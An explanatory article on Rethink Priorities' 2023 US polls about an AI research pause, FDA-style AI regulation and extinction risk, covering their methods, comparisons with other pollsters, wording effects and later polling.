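# Rethink Priorities' 2023 US polls on an AI pause, AI regulation and extinction risk

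## Who ran the polls and how the percentages were produced

In April and June 2023, the American think tank Rethink Priorities polled US adults, about 2,400 each time, on a pause in some AI research, federal regulation of AI and the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. That August it published a smaller study of people who disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, based on reasons they wrote in their own words.

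The polls followed soon after two public appeals. One was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the "pause letter"), which called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The polling company YouGov soon polled the public about the idea. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists a YouGov poll of 20,810 people on 3 April and a follow-up with 1,000 on 11 April. Rethink Priorities designed its April poll largely to test whether YouGov's results would hold under different wording.

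The other appeal came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, on 30 May. Its one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023). The CAIS *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. Rethink Priorities was asking the public about the statement three days after its release.

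### The three studies

Rethink Priorities is a registered nonprofit that does policy research and regularly polls the public. It takes no money from candidates or party committees. Jamie Elsey and David Moss wrote up both the April and June polls. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported the April poll on 22 May. That poll had 2,523 participants, and its estimates are based on 2,444 of them. For the June poll, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 people on 2 and 3 June and kept 2,407.

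*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* appeared on 15 August, credited to David Moss and Willem Sleegers. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 people who had not taken its earlier AI surveys, asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, and asked them to explain their answer. Lance Bush sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and Moss checked the sorting. Half of those 342 were 30 or younger, and their answers were not reweighted to match the US population, so the August percentages describe only these respondents.

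The April poll was apparently conducted on a single day, 14 April. Elsey and Moss give that date in the PDF, and AI Impacts lists it too. The version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum also has 14 April in its summary, but its appendix and a passage on worry have 21 April, which looks like a mistake.

### Recruitment

All three studies used Prolific, an online platform whose members sign up to answer surveys for pay. Their samples are therefore opt-in, not drawn at random from the population. People with strong feelings about AI might be more likely to click on a poll about it, so Elsey and Moss listed the poll as "A survey about current attitudes", and members learned the subject only after they had entered. The April poll took about five minutes and paid £0.75 (roughly $0.93), while the June poll took about four minutes and paid £0.60. Both rates work out to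 £9 an hour.

Any Prolific member aged 18 or over and living in the United States could take part. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for groups such as older people or people without a degree, and relied entirely on statistical adjustment afterwards to balance the sample. To catch people who click without reading, they put two attention checks among the demographic questions, one at the start and one towards the end, and dropped anyone who failed either. The April poll lost 79 people and the June poll 96, or 3 to 4% of those recruited, because of failed checks, missing consent or unfinished questionnaires.

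### From answers to population estimates

The published percentages are estimates from multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), rather than simple counts of answers. This method models answers by demographic group and then reweights the groups to match the population.

For each question, Elsey and Moss first used a regression to estimate how answers vary with a respondent's state, region, age bracket, education, household income, sex, race and party identification, and with the Republican share of the state's vote in 2020. They also let the effect of sex differ by race and the effect of education differ by age. "Multilevel" refers to how the regression treats small groups. For example, the estimate for a state with few respondents also draws on the answers of similar people elsewhere, so that a few unusual replies don't change it too much.

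Poststratification then combines the groups into a national estimate, weighting each group by the number of adults in it. If N is the number of adults in a group and p is the group's support as predicted by the regression, the national estimate is the sum of N × p over all groups, divided by the sum of N. The group sizes came from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. That survey has no data on party, so Elsey and Moss estimated each group's party make-up from Harvard's 2020 Cooperative Election Study.

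This invented example weights responses by age alone. Suppose 70% of a sample is under 45 and 30% is older, and that 46% of the younger group and 60% of the older group support a policy. The raw result is 0.70 × 46 + 0.30 × 60 = 50.2%. If only 45% of adults in the population are under 45, the reweighted result is 0.45 × 46 + 0.55 × 60 = 53.7%. The result rises because the older group now counts in proportion to its share of the population.

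MRP has little advantage over raking, a much older weighting technique, for estimating national percentages. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* tested both on four facts about US adults that opt-in samples had got badly wrong, such as how many had voted in 2014, and they removed about the same amount of error from the national figures. MRP did clearly better for Hispanic adults, while results for other groups were mixed. The choice of traits to adjust for mattered more, and adding political traits improved accuracy more than demographics could alone. Pew's political traits were party identification, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity. Elsey and Moss used fewer, party identification and the state's vote share, which is still better than using demographics alone.

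Each estimate has a 95% interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability if the model is right. The interval's width depends on how the answers to a question split and how much data there is for the group being estimated, so Elsey and Moss give no single margin of error for the whole poll. In the June poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of adults would put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%. That is somewhat wider than the interval for a random sample of the same size, which would be about 1.3 points either way.

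That definition depends heavily on the model being right. In slides for the annual conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Langer (2026) quoted the association's guidance that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading" and that pollsters should avoid claims of representativeness. Elsey and Moss organized their disclosures along AAPOR's lines and explained that their intervals come from a model, but they still used the label "margin of error". Rethink Priorities calls the April poll "nationally-representative" on its website, though the method cannot guarantee that.

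### What reweighting cannot repair

An online panel excludes people who never use the internet, who made up about 7% of US adults according to a 2021 Pew figure that Elsey and Moss cite. If their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 percentage points, including them would shift the national figure by 1.4 points. Elsey and Moss also asked respondents how often they use the internet. They could not include the answers in the MRP model, so they ran a separate weighting that did. The results barely changed, and the same check in June had the same outcome. Where infrequent users did differ, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so if a sample of heavy users biased the results, it would understate concern.

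It is harder to correct for a trait that sets panel members apart when neither the model nor the internet check includes it. In the invented example, reweighting works only if the older people on the panel answer as older people in general would. If 50% of older adults outside the panel support the policy, rather than 60%, true support is 48.2%, and reweighting moves the estimate further from it, from 50.2% to 53.7%. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, describe the same problem with education. If the less educated people who answer a poll are unusually interested in politics, giving them extra weight overstates the public's interest in politics.

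Prolific members do seem to differ in ways that matter for AI. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Prolific members and to 1,099 people whom Ipsos and other panel companies had recruited to match the census. Of the Prolific members, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample. They were also more educated and more liberal, and they saw less risk in AI even after the researchers controlled for demographics. A ban on developing sentient AI had 57% support on Prolific and 66% in the comparison sample. The comparison is limited because the other sample also came from commercial panels that people choose to join, and because it dates from a year and a half after the Rethink Priorities polls, when many more people had used a chatbot. Still, it points the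 same way as the internet check. If the panel distorted the 2023 results, it probably made the public look less worried about AI than it was.

Researchers disagree about how inaccurate opt-in polls are, and most of those involved have a financial interest in the answer. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three panels recruited at random with three opt-in suppliers, using 29,937 interviews from 2021. In *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) argue that opt-in polls are less accurate overall and that nobody can tell beforehand when one will fail badly. They work for NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago that runs a randomly recruited panel. Enns and Marshall, who work for the survey firm Verasight, reply that only 1.6 to 3.4% of the people invited to the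 most rigorous random samples now take part, so those samples are largely self-selected too. They add that the opt-in suppliers in Pew's test used only crude quotas. By their count, polls with random samples had a larger average error than opt-in polls in the 2020 presidential election.

Dutwin (2025) of NORC, in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels*, acknowledges that opt-in panels often land close to national benchmarks but says the problem lies in subgroups, where errors for young, Black and Hispanic adults have reached 15 points. This suggests that the 51% to 25% lead in favor of a pause in the Rethink Priorities polls would survive an error of several points, though it is less certain that support exceeds half. The breakdowns by age or party deserve less confidence than the totals.

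A newer concern is that chatbots write some survey answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study funded by the company Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 panel companies as machine-written, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. These rates are little guide to the spring of 2023, when chatbots were far less capable.

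### Agendas and withheld questions

In its catalogue, AI Impacts cautioned on both polls that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and that its decision to release a survey may depend on the results. It attached the same note to the pollster Data for Progress. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) repeats the point about agendas in a footnote. AI Impacts still counted the polls among the "high-quality" ones, and it used a stronger label for the AI Policy Institute, calling it a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

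Some caution about these polls is reasonable. Rethink Priorities published on a forum where many readers work on AI risk, and one of its former employees, Holly Elmore, went on to campaign for a pause. A pollster in that position could report every number honestly and still mislead readers by not publishing polls with inconvenient results.

Several things count against that suspicion. Rethink Priorities paid for the polls itself, so no client could shape the questions or block the results, though no outsider could force it to publish them either. The reports include the question wording, the recruitment terms, the model's variables and the known weaknesses. They also include results that an advocate would have preferred to leave out: most people worried little about AI from day to day, about 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, and more people expected good than harm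 from it. The August study is entirely about why people disagreed.

None of this can rule out unpublished polls. The June questionnaire had three further questions about AI, which Rethink Priorities describes as "currently withheld for private analyses". The June report contains neither their wording nor their results. They may have been about AI as a policy issue, since Elsey and Moss write in the methods appendix that the poll covered AI risk "and its importance as a policy issue", and none of the published questions asks about that directly.

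## What people said about a pause and FDA-style regulation

In the April poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Seventy percent said yes, 21% said no and 9% didn't know.

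Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every demographic group that Elsey and Moss examined, and support for regulation was also broad. Women favored both policies more than men did, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Support for a pause was highest in the oldest age bracket. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans or independents did, but views on a pause did not clearly differ by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have imagined AI developers pausing voluntarily, without government intervention, or that some disliked the FDA model in particular.

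Women and older people were more in favor of a pause than men and younger people, even though they were more doubtful that AI will ever become more intelligent than humans, so belief that AI will surpass humans doesn't explain these differences.

### The wording of the pause question

Elsey and Moss adapted their question from one that YouGov (2023) asked on 3 April. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In that poll, 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. Respondents had been given the signatories' case for a pause but no arguments against it.

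Elsey and Moss made two changes to reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give whatever answer a question seems to invite. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and they added a short statement of the opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders". The second change probably matters more than it looks, because it puts people of the same standing on both sides.

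YouGov also tested three wordings of the question in a poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, randomly assigning each respondent to one. A plain version without arguments got 57% support and 22% opposition, while the original version got 61% and 19%. A balanced version, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. Elsey and Moss give the ranges as 58 to 61% support and 19 to 23% opposition, which differ from these figures by a point in places, probably because of rounding.

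The experiment was too small to settle that. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 333 people, and two groups would have to differ by 7 or 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 5 points.

The table compares the pause polls of 2023. Its last column gives supporters as a share of respondents, excluding those who were neutral or unsure. The figures for June, July and August come from AI Impacts' catalogue.

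| Poll | Proposal and context | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, signatories' case only | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Signatories' and critics' cases | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Pause on some research, both sides' views | 51% | 25% | 67% |
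| YouGov, June | Six-month pause | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Legally enforced pause on advanced research | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| YouGov, August | Six-month pause | 58% | 19% | 75% |

Elsey and Moss offered a neutral option, while YouGov's April question offered only "not sure", but this difference doesn't explain much of the gap in support. A neutral option usually draws people away from both sides, which could make support look lower without any change in opinion. But Elsey and Moss's April poll had only slightly more people who took no side than YouGov's balanced version (24% compared with about 20%), and its support was still 8 points lower among those who did take a side. The neutral option could explain that 8-point difference only if lukewarm supporters chose it much more than lukewarm opponents did. The AI Impacts catalogue doesn't break down the 26% who took neither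 side in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

### Is support "robust"?

Elsey and Moss describe support for a pause as "robust across different framings and surveys". This is right about the direction of opinion, since supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in all eight results, including the one from the version of the question with no arguments.

The level of support is much less stable, ranging from 49% to 69%. The polls don't show why Elsey and Moss got a lower figure than YouGov. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may be the reason, which is plausible, but they also ran their poll a few days later, with a different panel, different answer options and a different weighting method. Although YouGov randomly assigned wordings within its own poll, nobody randomly assigned people between YouGov's version and Elsey and Moss's.

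Support also shifted in YouGov's polls when the wording stayed the same. Under the original wording, it fell from 69% to 61% in about a week. The second poll covered citizens rather than all adults, and it asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction, which might have been expected to raise support. YouGov points out that the first poll came soon after the letter's release. Whatever the cause, the 8-point drop is nearly as large as the gap between YouGov's balanced version and the April poll. The press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), which Rethink Priorities issued that September, makes the safer claim that support for a pause "outstrips opposition across different framings and surveys".

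The support also has limits. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First asked about banning new research into AI. According to AI Impacts, 24% called a ban a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. But making a pause legally enforceable may not reduce support much. The AI Policy Institute asked about a legally enforced pause and got almost the same split as Elsey and Moss, though the institute polled only voters and itself campaigns for caution.

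### Regulation by an agency like the FDA

The regulation question had a much closer precedent in a Monmouth University phone poll of 805 people from January 2023. Monmouth asked whether they favored having "a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", with the same comparison to the FDA, and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. Elsey and Moss used nearly the same words less than three months later and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. The Monmouth poll's sampling error is about 3.5 points either way, so chance can't explain the 15-point difference in support.

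Several things could explain the difference between the two polls. The pause letter and a lot of AI news came between them. Monmouth polled by phone and offered the choices "favor" and "oppose", while Rethink Priorities polled online and offered "yes" and "no". People with no firm view tend to say yes. Only about 4% of Monmouth's respondents gave neither answer. The Prolific panel may also have contributed, since its members are more liberal than the public and Democrats were more supportive of regulation, although Elsey and Moss adjusted for party.

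Public First also used the FDA comparison. In its March 2023 poll of 2,052 people, 50% thought creating such an agency for AI models was a good idea and 23% thought it a bad one. Among people who took a side, a majority were in favor in all three polls: 57% in Monmouth's, 68% in Public First's and 77% in Rethink Priorities'. Quoting the 70% figure alone leaves out the two polls that found less support.

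Elsey and Moss were less careful with the question about FDA-style regulation than with the one on a pause. They included no opposing argument and mentioned no drawback, such as delayed products or higher prices. They also didn't explain the comparison to the FDA. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Applied strictly to AI, that would mean no new model could go on sale without a government license. Some people who said yes may have had that in mind, while others may have meant only that the federal government should oversee the industry in some way. The vaguer idea does seem popular. A November 2022 poll by Harris and the research organization MITRE found 82% in favor of government regulation of AI.

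Other spring 2023 polls listed by AI Impacts suggest that a reminder of the downsides would have lowered the figure without reversing the result. When Ipsos asked people in April which was the bigger risk, 75% chose unchecked development of AI and 21% chose government regulation slowing it down. In a Fox News poll the same month, 76% of registered voters said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% had a great deal of or some confidence that it could do so properly.

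### More good than harm?

From the April poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, 19% expected an even balance and 2% had no opinion. In Monmouth's January poll, 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Elsey and Moss call this result their largest departure from earlier polls and say the cause isn't clear.

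Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's wording affected the responses. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring to mind the hostile robots of films rather than something like a translation app. Monmouth also offered fewer answer options, so people who leaned only slightly towards good may have chosen "equal".

The answer scale can't explain the whole difference. The "equal" group was 27 points smaller in the April poll than in Monmouth's. If all 27 points had gone to "more good", that answer would have risen from 9% to 36%, well short of 48%, and the share expecting more harm would not have fallen. Something else must account for at least another 10 points or so, perhaps the description of AI, the news or the people on the panel.

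Other pollsters' results suggest that the April figure was too optimistic, although they asked different questions. In April 2023, Fox News found that 38% of registered voters thought AI was a good thing for society and 46% a bad thing. In May, Quinnipiac University found that 54% thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% thought it would benefit humanity. In June, YouGov found that 29% expected positive effects on society and 35% negative. The AI Impacts catalogue doesn't record any of these pollsters using Monmouth's phrase to describe AI. Part of the explanation is probably that Prolific members tend to see less risk in AI. If so, the claim that Americans expected more good than harm is the weakest of the April poll's main findings.

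Men were more optimistic than women. Democrats and Republicans were both more optimistic than independents, mainly because independents more often chose the neutral answer.

### Who supported the policies, and did they mean it?

Elsey and Moss also looked at which attitudes went together by running a regression for each policy, with respondents' other views on AI as predictors and controls for demographics and party. To isolate one attitude, they varied it while holding the other views at their median, then averaged the predictions over the demographic groups.

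People were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Opposition was especially common among those who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm, and they were also more likely to oppose regulation. People who worried more or thought extinction more likely tended to support regulation, but Elsey and Moss found these links too weak to rely on.

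Only 28% of adults worried about AI a fair amount or more in daily life, which leaves 72% who worried only a little or not at all. Since 70% wanted regulation, at least 42% of all adults must have wanted it despite having little or no worry (70 + 72 − 100), and they made up most of its supporters. The equivalent minimum for a pause is 23%. A person can want an agency to check new drugs without worrying much about side effects, and many people seem to have thought of AI in the same way.

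Many respondents may also have hardly thought about the subject. Elsey and Moss warned that it was complicated and new to most of them, and that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot by people with no prior view. They cited a 1980 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by George Bishop and colleagues, who found that about a third of the people they asked gave an opinion on a Public Affairs Act that did not exist.

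The pause letter was real, and the pollsters explained it. But in Monmouth's January poll only 60% of people had heard of ChatGPT or anything like it, and the letter was barely three weeks old when Rethink Priorities asked about it. Many respondents must have first learned of the idea from the pollster's one or two sentences about it, which is when wording should matter most.

The answers weren't random, because they lined up with what the same people said about harm and worry, but they could still have been improvised. Someone who has never considered a pause but dislikes the sound of AI will say yes to one, and will also say that AI does more harm than good. YouGov's support figure hardly moved between April and August 2023, and the pollster Data for Progress got the same 62% to 27% split on a dedicated federal agency in March and September. This stability doesn't rule out improvisation,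 because a fresh sample improvising answers to the same question would probably give the same totals.

Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary and said they had begun interview-style research into how people understand such questions. They expected the public to be broadly receptive to well-designed regulation but thought there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions.

### Polls since 2023

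Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) contains the closest recent match to the pause question. In July and August 2025, the company asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations are in place. It found that 67% were in favor, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

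This is not evidence that support rose from 51%. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, mentioned no opponents and offered no neutral option. In those respects its question resembles YouGov's first one, which found 69% support and 13% opposition in April 2023. Verasight's proposal also differed in having no six-month limit and covering only systems more capable than people at most tasks. If anything, the Verasight and YouGov results suggest that opinion had moved little in two years.

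More recent polls have mostly been about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The concern crossed party lines, as support for a pause had in 2023.

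People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. It is hard to say whether support for a slowdown has grown since 2023, because the early polls disagreed so widely. In March 2023, Public First found 33% in favor of slowing down in a poll that also offered the option of continuing at the same pace. Four months later, the AI Policy Institute found 72% in favor.

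Large majorities still support regulating AI. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, as MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in October. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an August 2026 survey that posed the most direct trade-off. In that survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. That is 70% of those who took a side, compared with 77% in the April 2023 poll, where respondents didn't have to weigh regulation against anything else. Part of the difference may be that "strict" regulation is a bigger demand than regulation by an agency.

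Ortutay and Sanders report a similar order of priorities. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Attitudes to AI itself have become more negative. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rethink Priorities has not repeated its good-versus-harm question in its newer tracking survey, but in early 2025 it had about 2,800 adults rate several statements from −3 to +3. It reported an average of 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for the view that AI development should speed up.

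Americans now have more experience with AI to base their answers on. In the same March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, and that 27% had never used AI tools.

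## What people said about extinction from AI

### Agreement with the CAIS statement

Rethink Priorities estimated from the June poll that 59% of US adults agreed with the CAIS statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. People often say yes to agree-or-disagree questions, but the results were similar when the poll asked whether they supported or opposed the statement, with 58% in support, 22% opposed and 18% neutral. The poll varied which version respondents saw first and whether the answer options ran from positive to negative or the reverse, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain the majority. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority in every age group backed the statement.

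Two other pollsters used the same sentence that summer. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) reports that 55% of 2,000 adult citizens polled from 1 to 5 June agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. In July, according to AI Impacts, the AI Policy Institute found that 70% of voters agreed and 11% disagreed. Among people who took a side, agreement was 69% in the Rethink Priorities poll, 75% in YouGov's and 86% in the AI Policy Institute's. The Rethink Priorities and YouGov polls ran in the same week, so news can't explain the difference between them. The AI Policy Institute, whose figure is the outlier, campaigns for caution.

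The UK Government tested nearly the same sentence in several countries and found agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

The statement is easy to endorse because it names no policy or tradeoff, and neither Rethink Priorities nor YouGov showed respondents an argument against it. Elsey and Moss warned that people who agree with it may not support specific policies that would treat AI as a risk comparable to pandemics or nuclear war. They added that someone can also reject the comparison and still want action on AI. People can agree with the statement without believing that extinction is likely, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably want governments to reduce it.

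### How likely people thought extinction was

Pollsters asked about the likelihood of extinction in several ways in spring 2023 and got very different answers.

| Poll | Period | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Next 100 years | Six options, from 1 in 10,000 to over 1 in 2 | Median 1% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No limit | Words | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Next 10 years | Words | 9% at least moderately likely |
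| Rethink Priorities, April | Next 50 years | Words | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June | By 2100 | Any percentage | Median 15% |

Some of the variation is reasonable, since more can happen in 50 years than in 10. Elsey and Moss set time limits because they suspected that some of YouGov's respondents were thinking of the very distant future. In both of their April questions, "not at all likely" was the most common answer, and older people were less likely than younger people to see any chance of extinction.

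When the June poll asked people to put a number on the chance of extinction from AI, the mean answer was 26%, the median (the middle answer) was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. These figures differ because many people gave very low numbers and a long tail gave high ones. For example, if eleven people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 15, 25, 40, 50, 60 and 90%, the most common answer would be 1%, the median 15% and the mean about 26%. If the person who answered 90% had answered 20% instead, the mean would drop below 20% while the other two figures stayed the same.

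The mean therefore depends heavily on a minority with high estimates. Elsey and Moss said the mean could mislead and advised reporting the whole distribution of such answers. AI researchers' answers are skewed too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

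People also seem to rate the risk differently in words than in numbers. Rethink Priorities reported that 66% had answered "not at all likely" in April, apparently to the 10-year question. In June, only 13% gave a chance of exactly zero. The longer period in June explains part of that gap, but many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would probably still give a small positive number if asked for one.

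Public First (2023) gave people a fixed list of chances for extinction from AI. 25% chose 1 in 10,000, 9% chose 1 in 1,000, 11% chose 1 in 100, 12% chose 1 in 10, 7% chose 1 in 2 and 7% chose a higher chance, while 28% didn't know. The median among those who picked a figure was 1 in 100.

That list of options may have lowered the answers. Half of the options were 1% or less, which could make a tiny chance look like a normal answer, and none were between 1% and 10%. An empty box for a percentage may raise answers, because people rarely use fractions of a percent. Timing may also have mattered, since Public First finished its poll on 19 March, before the pause letter came out.

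The two polls' results are closer than their medians suggest. In Public First's poll, 37% of those who gave a figure put the chance at 10% or higher, while in June about half of adults put it at 15% or higher. Public First's write-up, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), obscures this by giving the share who chose at least 10% as 19% in one place and as 26% of people with an opinion in another. According to the company's tables, 26% is the share of all respondents, including those who didn't know.

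The Forecasting Research Institute found that format had a far larger effect. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers, so the second figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believed. But if a change of format can change estimates that much, most people probably had no particular number in mind.

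### Did people really believe 15%?

AI Impacts argued that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15% because people see several other risks as bigger. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of the different causes add up and can't total more than 100%. The April poll named five causes. If someone gave AI 15% and each of the other four more than that, the total would exceed 75%. Few people who worry little about AI day to day seem likely to think humanity will probably be extinct by 2100.

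When Rethink Priorities asked in April which cause was most likely to drive humanity extinct, 42% of respondents chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid impact, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

Each person could pick only one cause of extinction, so the results don't show how many people ranked AI second. If everyone thought nuclear war had a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 15% chance, nobody would pick AI. Rethink Priorities told a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI could be many people's second choice, in which case it would rank much higher if people rated every risk. It also suspected that some respondents chose the risk they thought a good person on their political side was supposed to choose. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change, and Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war. About 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans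 picked AI.

Polls that accept more than one answer suggest that AI was a second or third choice for some people, but not for most. Rethink Priorities reports that when the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of extinction in their own words, about 7% mentioned AI. In Rethink Priorities' own survey of 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. YouGov let British respondents choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, and 17% included AI. In a YouGov poll described by AI Impacts, Americans rated nine threats separately, and AI ranked seventh for likelihood and fifth for concern.

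These results make it hard to believe that the typical American saw AI as one of the main threats to human survival. They don't prove that the typical estimate was well below 15%, because nobody asked the June respondents for the chance of nuclear war or a pandemic. They might have said 20% or 30% for those, in which case the totals would make no sense and all the estimates, including the 15% for AI, would be inflated. AI Impacts is probably right that 15% overstates what people believed, but the way the number changes with the format is stronger evidence of this than the ranking, which shows only where AI stood relative to other threats.

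### Did people hide their views?

A poll can also mismeasure beliefs if people give the answer they think sounds best, which researchers call social desirability bias. Elsey and Moss noted that this could skew the results in either direction. Some people might hide their fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, while others might exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive.

Elsey and Moss looked for such bias indirectly in the April poll by asking people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. Someone who won't admit to an embarrassing view may still be honest about how common they think it is. Respondents chose from ranges such as 0–10%, and Elsey and Moss fitted a curve to those choices to estimate exact percentages. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of adults said they held the view when asked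 directly.

The gap may exist because some people hid their concern, because people overestimate how many others expect extinction, or because they are bad at answering an unfamiliar kind of question. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so Elsey and Moss didn't conclude that some people were hiding their concern. Careless guessing alone would also raise the average, because when the true figure is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but as much as 91 points too high. The most common guess was 0–10%, which matches the direct result.

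In the British polls, more people chose AI from YouGov's list than named it unprompted. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but worry that naming it will look silly.

### Worry in daily life

In April, YouGov had found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Elsey and Moss thought the question was ambiguous, since "concerned" could mean that people thought extinction likely, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. They instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. In April, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all, compared with 68% in June. They had no comparable figures for other issues, so the polls can't show whether this level of worry was unusually low.

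Worry about AI was most strongly linked to expecting it to do more harm than good, less strongly to expecting extinction, and least strongly to believing that AI would surpass human intelligence. Elsey and Moss suggest that job loss and similar harms are easier to picture than extinction.

To compare two polls, they used a measure called the probability of superiority. It is the chance that a person picked at random from one poll reports more worry than a person picked at random from the other, with ties counted as half:

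probability of superiority = (pairs where A is higher + 0.5 × pairs where A and B are equal) ÷ all pairs

A result of 50% means that neither group tends to worry more. Rethink Priorities got 52% for June compared with April. Based on the published percentages, in pairs of one June and one April respondent, the June respondent would be more worried in about 36% and equally worried in about 31%. Counting ties as half gives roughly 52%. A difference that small could easily be chance.

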